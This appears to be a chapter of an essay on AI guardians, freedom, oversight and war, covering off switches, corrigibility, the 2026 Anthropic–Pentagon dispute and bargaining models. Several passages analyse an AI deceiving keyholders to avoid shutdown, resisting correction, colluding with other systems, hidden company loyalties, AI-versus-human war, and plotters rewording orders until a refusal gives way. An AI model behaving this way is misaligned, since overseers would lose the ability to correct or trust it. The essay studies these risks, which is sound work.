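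Luck finds support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's work on parenting. Gheaus argues that parents cannot give children adequate care and intimacy without some power to dominate them, so a good upbringing can only minimize that power. Luck adds that this shows only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are relevantly like children.

In his final section he says that building a friendly superintelligence may well be very bad, but that the loss of freedom would not be the reason if the right kind of agent caused it. He makes the same point about an alien civilisation that could interfere with us but is so wise and kind that it would do so only when it was right to. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. He isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would be this kind of agent, but hopes he would not begrudge its existence if it were.

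Luck's examples are good evidence that nobody should have unlimited freedom, but weaker evidence that whoever limits it should be beyond challenge. Parents have authority over their children, but a court can remove a child from abusive parents, and the authority ends when the child grows up. In the story about the aliens, the AI stops humanity from dominating others, which believers in non-domination would welcome. Luck could reply that people so corrupt would misuse any check they had on the AI, and in that extreme case he is probably right. But wishing for a perfect being is also different from building a powerful one, because Swinburne's God is good by definition, while an AI company would have to show that its product was good.

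How much the lost freedom matters also depends on the alternatives. Luck compares building superintelligence to boarding a plane. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash. He adds in a note that this assumes the alternatives are no worse. Torres thinks they are worse, as if the airport were on fire. Even Sparrow concedes that people might in some circumstances have to agree to become an AI's pets, though he wants them to see this as a threat rather than a promise.

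### Whether citizens also dominate one another

Simpson argues that if Pettit's definition is right, nobody who lives among other people could be free, with or without a guardian. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. Any two of them could overpower the slave together, but none could alone. Simpson thinks they still dominate the slave, because only their goodwill keeps them from joining forces, and the slave would be wise to stay on good terms with them.

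Even without a superintelligence, everyone is subject to other people's power, since enough of their neighbours could always combine against them. The state can protect people from their neighbours, but Pettit says that citizens must then be able to resist the state. Simpson replies that citizens with that much collective power could crush any individual. If Simpson is right, nobody has the freedom that a superintelligent guardian would take away. The guardian might even improve people's position by replacing millions of potential masters with a single benevolent one.

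The philosopher Niko Kolodny developed a similar objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023), and Pettit answered him in 2026. Pettit distinguishes an agent that can interfere with you now from one that might come into being. Strangers who might one day unite against you are only a possible source of domination. They become an actual one when they know they could count on each other. In Pettit's example, someone enters a café full of hostile racists. The racists dominate the newcomer if each knows the others would back him up, even if nobody says a word.

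Citizens who control a government do act together, so Pettit adds a distinction between groups that make plans and groups that only follow them. A local council can work out what to do in almost any situation. The lifeguards it hires only have ready plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current. Pettit thinks the people of a democracy are like the lifeguards. Their constitution gives them ways to vote governments out and challenge them in court, but no plan for attacking one citizen. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them the power to hunt down cyclists together. Kolodny replies that the people could simply stop restraining the state and let it attack someone. Pettit answers that having a plan for restraining the state doesn't give the people a plan to stop restraining it.

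This answer works well for citizens with no history of joint violence, but less well for a minority whose neighbours already know how to form a mob. Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of India's lowest social group, who draws water from a well in a village where people once lynched Dalits for doing so. The villagers have since sincerely given up caste. Pettit's account implies that the man is free once nobody could count on others to join an attack, but it is hard to say how long that would take.

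The distinction does not help a guardian, because a guardian would be a single agent that made its own plans and knew its own strength. Several AI systems that might combine against people are a harder case. Copies of one model could probably predict each other's behaviour very well, which would make them more like the customers in the café than the strangers in the street.

### Three verdicts on the same guardian

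Whether people are free under a guardian depends on the kind of freedom in question. In the table, each system is assumed to do what its designers intended.

| System | Non-interference | Non-domination | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian that stops only mass killing | Slight loss | Lost | Only by its permission |
| Guardian that also corrects everyday wrongs | Heavy loss | Lost | Lost |
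| Guardian that carries out every majority vote | Depends on the votes | Lost | Only by its permission |
| System that cannot want to do more than stop mass killing | Slight loss | Kept, if a disabling inner limit is enough | Kept, except over the limit itself |
| System that people can remove | Depends on its duties | Kept, if the power to remove it is real and shared | Kept |

Someone who cares only about non-interference has little to fear from the guardian in the first row. It interferes with almost nobody, and by preventing massacres it protects many people from the worst interference. Simpson describes critics of Pettit who think freedom depends on how much interference people can expect over time. These critics could say that people under a reliably kind guardian would be freer than citizens of any existing state.

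Simpson argues that because we always depend on other people's restraint, freedom must be compatible with relying on their virtue. If so, a virtuous guardian would not threaten freedom. But when one citizen acts badly, others can usually contain the damage, and nobody could do that if the guardian acted badly.

Unlike Pettit, Kolodny thinks the deepest complaint against slavery is about being placed beneath another human being. He holds that only natural persons can stand in this relation, so, read literally, his view implies that a machine could not make anyone its inferior. This may explain why some people would find an impartial AI less humiliating than a human dictator. Sparrow's comparison with pets suggests that a machine could make people its inferiors, since a pet's status seems low even though its owner belongs to another species.

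The loss of self-government is easier to overlook. Under the guardian in the first row, people could hold elections and write nearly all their own laws, but not change the rule that the guardian enforces. By Pettit's test, people control their government if those who lose a decision can put it down to tough luck. For example, a decision to build a prison near someone who objects passes if a fair system could have produced the same result without any ill will from the authorities. A guardian might treat everyone just as fairly, but it would do so by choice. A citizen who thought it had made a mistake could not campaign to replace it or emigrate to escape it.

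### A guardian that people could switch off

If people could switch the system off, they would no longer depend entirely on its will, and strictly speaking it would not be a guardian. But anyone planning a massacre would also want to switch it off, so the switch might bring back the danger the system was built to remove.

Dividing control of the off switch would help protect it from attackers. Suppose 101 people each hold a key, and each has a 1 per cent chance every year of turning it for an attacker, because of bribes, threats or conviction. If one key were enough to turn the system off, there would be a 64 per cent chance each year of that happening. If it took 51 keys and the keyholders acted independently, the chance would be practically zero.

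The same rule has to work when the system goes wrong. If each keyholder has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the fault, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least 51 of them will act. If the system can mislead them so that each has only a 40 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least 51 act falls to 2 per cent. A good deception would also fool many keyholders at once, so adding more of them might not help.

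Rost sees this as a general problem with overseeing superintelligence. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its head and appoint someone else. Such checks are normally independent, so one can fail while the others still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence they would weaken together, because each depends on people being able to judge what the system is doing.

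People might also be afraid to use the switch. In the earlier example of 8,000 would-be killers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per year, turning the system off for one month would carry a 6 per cent risk of a catastrophic attack. If AI had raised each killer's chance to 1 in 400, the risk would be 81 per cent, and higher still if plotters had prepared in advance. In the world Torres describes, where nothing else can keep the peace, people could hardly ever risk turning the system off, and it could do a great deal of harm before they did. If they could safely do without it for a month, the switch would be a real check, but they would also need the system less than Torres thinks.

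The system must also let people use the switch. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Rost discusses several reasons a superintelligence might be corrigible. It might value human control, either because of its training or because it had concluded that keeping people's trust was worthwhile. In both cases the switch works only because the system allows it, so by Pettit's standard people still depend on its will. Alternatively, its design might make resistance impossible however clever it was. That would satisfy Pettit, but Rost reports that nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable.

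Rost compares a superintelligence to a Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. The people around him expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't. A superintelligence might have no reason to fear human disapproval.

Replacing the system might be more realistic than switching it off. Citizens of a democracy control their government by voting ministers out while the police keep working. Similarly, a second, independently built system that could take over at once would let people replace the first without leaving themselves undefended. Rost suggests a related approach, in which several systems with different goals check one another, although people would then have to make sure that the systems did not collude.

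People would also have to keep some ability to govern without superintelligent systems. Rost expects legislatures to hand a successful system one task after another, each time for a good reason, and emergencies to extend its powers. After fifty years there might be few experienced detectives or judges left to take over. Having human institutions do the work themselves for regular periods would preserve those skills, but it would make people somewhat less safe.

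Even if the switch protected people from the machine, the keyholders would need watching too, because any 51 of them could threaten to end the peace unless everyone else obeyed.

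## How rulers who command AI can be kept answerable

The people who control a peacekeeping AI need someone to restrain them, as any government does. In the past, citizens could restrain their rulers partly because the rulers needed their help.

### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong enough to check each other, a range they call the narrow corridor. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's account, a society leaves the corridor when its state becomes either an "absent Leviathan", too weak to keep order, protect rights or provide basic services, or a "despotic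 Leviathan", strong enough to suppress society. "Leviathan" was Hobbes's name for the sovereign. A state can become despotic without changing any law if its power grows and society's does not.

The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups keep trying to gain power, and because a new technology can suddenly give one side an advantage. Bullock and colleagues cite research that links factory work to democracy, on the grounds that large industrial workforces made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which gave ordinary people more power over elites. If that is right, replacing those workers with machines could take away some of this power.

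Governments can regulate only what they can see, and AI could let them follow payments and movements in real time. But citizens and criminals could use it to invent false identities or build financial structures too complex for tax inspectors to untangle. Billions of AI agents might also produce more activity than any agency can monitor. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between the two sides. They also examine how AI could change officials' decisions, the structure of agencies and democratic feedback.

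Officials often decide how strictly to apply a rule. AGI could make many of these decisions faster, more cheaply and better, so governments would have good reasons to use it. It might be fairer too. The American tax agency's simple automated system audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are easy to process by fixed rules. Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of these audits. A more capable system could take unusual circumstances into account and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

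A government could also use AI to enforce every law to the letter. Tesla's self-driving software learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty junctions. Police can overlook this when a person does it, but it led to a recall of the software in 2022. A government that enforced all its laws this strictly could make people much less free without passing a new one. An agency that refused to automate, however, might be overwhelmed by applications and appeals that people use AI to write.

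Automation also moves an agency's decisions from local offices, where staff know the cases, to a central system that perhaps a handful of people control. In the extreme case, one AI does all of an agency's work by running copies of itself. One benefit Bullock and colleagues list is that such systems could carry out a legislature's wishes more reliably than human officials, who have their own aims. A despot would value the same reliability. Bullock and colleagues also warn that very few people will end up making the decisions unless governments deliberately build in ways for many people to contribute. Private organisations that coordinate thousands of AI agents may outperform the state, and people may stop seeing why they should obey it.

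Democratic feedback could become richer with "digital twins", models that predict how a particular citizen would vote, which researchers have begun to build. Bullock and colleagues suggest that someone whose twin is right 99 per cent of the time might reasonably let it represent them on questions they have no time to study. But if 100 million people did so and the errors all favoured one side, that side would gain a million wrong votes, enough to decide a close election. Whoever trained the twins could introduce such a bias deliberately. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people who delegate their votes lose the chance to take part in governing themselves.

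### When rulers no longer need people

Fisher (2025) argues in *Liberty by Design* that free societies depend on "implicit guardrails" that no constitution mentions. Employees can refuse to do something illegal, and those who comply may still tell the press. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order. Like Ball, Fisher expects these limits on leaders to vanish once machines do the work.

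Suppose a president plans to cancel an election, and any one of 20 commanders and senior officials can stop the plan by refusing to go along with it. If each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the plan has a 12 per cent chance of success. If AI that obeys every order replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 59 per cent, and if it replaces 18, to 81 per cent.

These invented figures assume that people decide independently, but in reality people tend to refuse together. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police and soldiers stood ready but held back, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. But nobody can count on people to refuse. Four months before the march, Chinese soldiers had fired on protesters in Beijing. Officials also refuse for bad reasons. In the American South of the 1950s, some resisted court orders to admit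 Black children to white schools, and machines that obeyed the courts would have protected freedom better. Still, a ruler who must persuade thousands of people has to worry about what they will accept.

If rulers no longer depend on people who can refuse orders, a bad government could also become permanent. Dictators usually fall because soldiers or allies desert them, because strikes and protests make the country ungovernable, because a foreign power intervenes, or because they die and their successors quarrel. Obedient machines would not desert, and strikes would do little harm to an economy that runs without workers. AI trained to pursue a dictator's aims could keep enforcing them after the dictator's death. Constant surveillance would make it even harder for an opposition to form.

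Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of falling have large effects over time. A regime with a 5 per cent risk each year has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, that chance would be 90 per cent, which would amount to lock-in under a national regime.

Rival countries could still overtake such a regime or deny it computer chips, and insiders could fight over who commands the AI, but citizens would be unwise to rely on either. Fisher concludes that citizens must strengthen their checks on power before strong AI arrives, because afterwards they may no longer have the power to do so. In Fisher's view, slowing down alone would let China win the race, so democracies should automate their governments and armed forces while improving oversight. Doing both will be hard, because rulers gain from automation immediately and have little reason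 to hurry the oversight.

### The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's military contracts was about who may limit the state's use of AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

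In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the department switch suppliers if it wanted to.

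On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier as a danger to national security. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had described Anthropic as hostile, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

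The government objected above all to a private company having a veto. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said that unelected tech executives would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

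Both sides had a good argument about accountability. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and no commander should have to call a company in the middle of a battle. But "lawful" includes everything legislators have not yet thought to forbid, and the executive usually interprets the law first. Congress could have settled the matter by permitting or banning the two uses for every supplier. That would have left the decision to people voters can replace, rather than to the officials who wanted to use the technology.

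On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that the law Hegseth had used, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary", did not apply to the company. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but found that it had acted illegally by going far beyond that to punish Anthropic.

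Hegseth had also acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and a different court, the D.C. Circuit, reviews decisions made under that law. On 25 September it upheld his decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

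The two courts also disagreed about the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which rests on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted against it only when the negotiations failed. The majority concluded that the department excluded Anthropic because of its refusal to agree, not its campaigning. The refusal explains why the department wanted a different supplier better than it explains why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

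Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that, under the ruling, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. She thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk.

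The rulings rest on different laws, so both could stand. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts, while the California ruling still blocked the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

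### Approval, audit, expiry and publication

A government could require several bodies to approve any use of force by AI, for example the president, a committee of the legislature and a court. A written rule would not be enough if the weapons obeyed the president alone, so the weapons would have to check for all the approvals. Suppose each body, deciding independently, would approve 20 per cent of unjustified uses of force and 90 per cent of justified ones. All three would then approve only 0.8 per cent of unjustified uses, but they would also block about 27 per cent of justified ones.

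| Approval needed from | Unjustified uses approved | Justified uses approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 90% |
| Any two of three independent bodies | 10% | 97% |
| All three independent bodies | 0.8% | 73% |
| All three, when one party controls them | 20% | 90% |

Requiring all three bodies to approve prevents nearly all abuse, but blocks more than a quarter of the uses people need for their protection. Requiring any two is better on both counts than trusting one. In the last row, the bodies always vote alike, so requiring three approvals gives no more protection than requiring one. The bodies can also make the same mistake if they all rely on the president's account of the facts. Some decisions are also too urgent for a vote. A legislature could approve narrow tasks in advance, such as shooting down incoming missiles, but a government would be tempted to stretch that permission.

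Approval is of little use unless someone checks what the AI does afterward. No judge can read millions of automated decisions a day, so Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use their own AI, with people still in charge. They would need complete records, systems about as capable as the government's, and computers the government could not switch off. Their AI should also come from a different developer, because two copies of the same model may miss the same faults.

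The government can defeat this check by withholding information or deleting records, because an auditor's AI cannot examine what it doesn't have. Late in 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asked about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. The article also reports that a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records of a project called Meridian, because accepting its lawyers' promise to do so would have meant trusting them without verification.

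Courts can also be slow or reluctant to intervene. Lin's final ruling came 177 days after Hegseth designated Anthropic, though she had issued a preliminary injunction earlier. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. AI could help courts read evidence faster, but it would not make judges more willing to overrule a government in wartime.

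An emergency power can have an end date, so that a government needs a new vote to keep it, but renewal easily becomes routine. If legislators have a 90 per cent chance of approving each 90-day extension, the power has a 66 per cent chance of still being in force a year after it began. If the chance of approval is 50 per cent, this falls to 6 per cent. A law could therefore require a larger majority for each extension, along with new evidence of danger. Even a power that expires on time may leave behind tools, such as a database or a trained model, that the next government can use.

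Governments could also publish the rules their AI follows, so that people can challenge them and courts can check whether the AI follows them. Bullock and colleagues point to Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts on the social network X when people from different political camps find them helpful. They think Community Notes has earned a high degree of trust because anyone can inspect its algorithm.

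Publishing the rules for a government's AI has two limits. First, modern AI learns much of its behaviour in training, so a model may not follow its written rules, and outsiders would also need proof that the government was running the version it had described. Second, some rules have to stay secret for a time, because a bomber who knew exactly what a scanner looked for could evade it. A ministry allowed to keep some rules secret will probably want to keep more secret than it needs to.

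### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If machines do the work of soldiers and officials, developers could train them to refuse orders that a conscientious person in those jobs would refuse. For instance, an AI might decline to help a president stay in office after losing an election. A milder form of this already exists. The D.C. Circuit describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

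Trained refusal has one large advantage over human refusal, because an AI has no career or family for a ruler to threaten. In the earlier example, if the AI that has replaced 18 of the 20 people refuses to help cancel the election 90 per cent of the time, the plan's chance of success falls from 81 to 8 per cent, which is lower than when all 20 were human.

A plotter with a private copy of the AI could reword an order after each refusal and try again, whereas one who tried to recruit one general after another would soon be arrested. If each wording had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, 22 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of success. The system would therefore have to report serious refusals to someone outside the government, such as a court. A ruler could also retrain the model, lie to it, or split the plan into tasks that look harmless. In a disputed election, both candidates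 might sincerely claim to be the lawful president, and the AI would have to decide whom to obey.

A ruler might also buy a different AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If each company decides what its models refuse, governments can reward the companies whose models refuse least. A refusal rule that applied to every supplier would remove that incentive.

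If developers write the rule, they gain power over the government, which is what Hegseth feared. A company that can train a model to refuse illegal orders can also train it to refuse orders that hurt the company, or secretly make it loyal to the company's executives. Nothing in the record before Lin showed that Anthropic had done either. But Michael's worry about hidden biases applies to AI in general, because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its inner workings.

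The less a government can do without an AI, the more power moves to the AI's developer. A model that refuses a task takes no action of its own, and officials can still give the work to people or another system. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The same refusal would be far more serious in a country that no longer had people who could do the job. As automation spreads, a company's right to withhold its product gradually becomes a veto over what the government can do.

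It would be safer for a legislature to write a short public list of orders that every government AI must refuse, such as orders to stop an election or arrest the judges of the highest court. Developers would train their models to follow the list, outside auditors would test them, and courts would settle disputes over what it means. The list would need constitutional protection so that a ruling party could not shorten it with a simple majority. Anyone could then see what the AI would refuse, and no company could add its own preferences without breaking the law.

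The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it harder for companies to act before such a law exists. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation regardless of motive, a defence secretary could exclude a model because it refused unlawful orders. The secretary would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the court accepted Hegseth's findings on both points.

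### An order to watch all private messages for 90 days

Suppose a government with all of these checks learns that a small group has made a deadly virus and plans to release it within three months. It doesn't know who they are. The president orders the government's AI to read every private message in the country for 90 days.

A long debate could be fatal, so the law lets the AI's search of messages begin at once but ends it after 72 hours unless a legislative committee and a court both approve. The committee and the court ask whether the AI could watch only people who have bought laboratory equipment. The president's advisers reply that the group probably stole its equipment. The committee and the court accept this, but they limit the search to evidence about the virus and forbid the police to use the messages for anything else. These checks work only if both bodies can see the original intelligence,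 because a summary by the president's own AI might leave out reasons for doubt.

They could also be too strict. If they rejected the order and the virus then killed a million people, many survivors would support a leader who promised to abolish the court. A state that fails to protect people can therefore leave the narrow corridor on one side and soon cross it into despotism on the other.

The government publishes the order, its purpose, its end date and the ban on other uses. It keeps the exact search patterns secret so that the plotters can't avoid them, and the court releases them later. Even so, the plotters can read the order and stop sending messages, so the committee has to decide whether the search would still find enough to justify reading everyone else's messages.

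After three weeks the AI has flagged 30,000 people. The court's auditors examine a random sample of 500 and find that 40 of them have no link to the virus but are organising protests against the government. That is 8 per cent, which suggests about 2,400 such people on the full list. The AI may have flagged them by accident, since protesters who complain about the government's handling of the virus use many of the same words as the plotters. The court orders the government to remove these people from the list and correct the search. If the government had chosen the 500 cases, the auditors might have found nothing.

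On day 60 an official asks the AI to name everyone campaigning against extending the order. The AI refuses and reports the request to the court. The official then asks who is likely to travel to the capital on the day of the vote, supposedly to plan for crowds. The AI may well answer, because planning for crowds is a legitimate reason to ask. To prevent this, the system would have to reject every question unrelated to the virus, however reasonable. The official could also copy the messages to another AI that never refuses, unless the storage system lets only the approved AI read them.

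By day 90 the police have arrested four people and believe two more are still free. The president asks for another 90 days. The law requires a two-thirds majority for an extension, and the vote narrowly fails. The government must now stop the search and delete the messages. Auditors check the computers they know about, but they can't rule out that someone has kept a copy elsewhere.

If the president ignores the vote, the court can rule that the search is illegal, but somebody has to carry out the ruling. Technicians could cut the connection to the messaging companies, and police officers could refuse to arrest the technicians. If AI that answers only to the president does both jobs, the ruling changes nothing. A society that wants its courts' rulings enforced should keep people in a few of these jobs, even when machines could do the work better.

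## Whether peace between states requires a world authority

A country whose courts and legislature can restrain its AI may still go to war with another country. Police can step in when one citizen attacks another, but no police force has authority over states. Hobbes's argument for a sovereign therefore seems to apply to states too, though how well it applies depends on why states fight.

### Why states fight when both would gain by settling

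War destroys things both sides want, so they should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out the bargaining model of war to explain why states sometimes fight anyway.

Suppose that countries A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, each has a 0.5 chance of winning all of it, and each loses 0.1 from the war, win or lose. Each can therefore expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, and prefers any share above 0.4 to war. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6, and B the rest, is better for both than war.

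The philosopher Simon Goldstein explains in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that states may still fight because they disagree about who would win or because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose A and B each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each then expects 0.6 from war, and no split of the prize gives both of them that much. With these losses, they can reach a deal only if their estimates of A's chance differ by no more than 20 percentage points. Talking may not bring the estimates together, since both sides have a reason to bluff.

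A first-strike advantage can also rule out a deal. If striking first raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, each side expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, and again no deal can give both that much. Even if neither side is greedy or mistaken, each may attack only because it fears the other is about to.

A change in the balance of power creates a different problem. Suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise to 0.8. A could then get 0.7 by fighting and would accept no less. B can therefore expect at most 0.3 later, compared with 0.4 from fighting now. A would promise to leave B 0.4 forever, but nobody could hold A to that promise once A was stronger.

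A could try to compensate B in advance. Suppose the goods the two sides share before the change are worth w times as much as those they share afterwards, and that a war now would fix the shares in both periods. Fighting gives B 0.4w + 0.4. The best peace A can offer gives B everything now and 0.3 later, or w + 0.3, so B does better by fighting if w is less than 1/6. A court that could enforce A's promise would remove B's reason to attack, and this is the best argument for a world authority in this model.

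### Why a race to superintelligence fits the model

A country that expects its rival to build superintelligence is like B, with little time left and a long future at stake. If the change is five years away and B cares equally about each of the 50 years after it, w is 1/10, and B would fight even if A handed over everything in the meantime. If the change were ten years away, w would be 1/5, and B would settle for 90 per cent of the present goods. Slower progress therefore leaves more room for a deal, though few governments would concede that much.

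The change in power could also be much larger than in the example. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner also thinks that swarms of tiny drones and better sensors could find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

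Nuclear weapons ought to make B more patient. If each side would lose 0.4 by fighting, whether now or later, B expects only 0.1 from fighting now. By waiting it might get as much as 0.6, because A would gain little from a war even after its chances of winning improved. But if superintelligence let A disarm B without losses of its own, A could later take everything. B would then fight now if w were less than 1/9, despite the terrible losses. So a rival that believes Aschenbrenner has a reason to attack that it would otherwise lack, even if he is wrong about the drones.

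Uncertainty, by contrast, makes war less likely. If B thinks the change has only an even chance of coming, the most it can hope to get later averages 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, which is more than it can get from war. Governments in 2026 largely disagreed about when superintelligence would arrive and how decisive it would be, and that confusion may have helped keep the peace.

B also has options short of full war. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A country that feared its rival's AI might similarly attack a few data centres. It might also steal the model and skip safety work to catch up.

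### War between humans and AI systems

Goldstein applies the model to a war between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power and conflicting goals. He thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong in this case. Nobody has fought such a war, and an AI system's scores on multiple-choice tests are little help in predicting whether it would win one. Many people might assume AI systems would always be docile and so see no need to bargain with them.

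Humans would be in B's position, because AI keeps improving, sometimes suddenly. The obvious compromises would also change the balance of power, and therefore the terms of the next deal. Letting AI systems improve themselves would make the systems stronger, and having them accept an off switch would make people stronger.

Such a war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the norm against using poison gas. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human armies can expect some restraint from each other because both have cities and civilians to lose, but AI systems may have neither.

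Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, trading with AI systems, giving them a territory such as Antarctica, and including them in democratic institutions. Some of these proposals conflict, because property, land and votes would give AI systems more reason to keep the peace but would also increase their power to start a conflict. He leaves out AI that is dramatically stronger than humanity, because people would have nothing to bargain with. His analysis therefore applies to the years before superintelligence.

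### The case for a world authority

Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world may need strong global governance, an institution that can make states cooperate on the gravest dangers even when they badly want to defect. His example is a weapon with which a country could destroy its enemy before the enemy could retaliate. A world authority could order every state to dismantle such weapons, and its inspectors could check that they had. It might keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated.

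Better policing within each country would not solve this problem. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on the ability of modern states to tax, conscript and persuade their populations, so giving governments more control at home might even make war worse.

Bostrom also thinks the authority could help stop attacks by individuals. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone else. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it is otherwise well governed and refused out of respect for privacy. A people who had voted against the Panopticon would then have it imposed from outside, and would lose self-government as well as privacy.

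Bostrom uses the Cold War as evidence that states may not cooperate even when they see the danger clearly. Both superpowers knew that a crisis could annihilate them. They could have greatly reduced the risk, and saved more than $10 trillion, by scrapping most of their nuclear weapons, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A new weapon might leave states far less time to cooperate. As with the Panopticon, Bostrom's argument covers only disasters on this scale and leaves open whether a world authority would be desirable overall. He notes that one dominant superpower could also serve the same purpose.

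*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that such a power could emerge without anyone planning it. Forethought reasons that whichever project builds the first AGI will decide whom the AGI obeys. If the AGI then quickly produces superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed and prevent rivals from building their own superintelligence. The project's governing board would then be a de facto world government, even if it chose to give the power back.

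Forethought thinks this scenario is plausible enough to prepare for, but its likelihood depends on how fast AI improves, how long it keeps improving, and how little the project needs from outsiders. A private company would be least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could take it over. Other countries could restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until it shared its AI.

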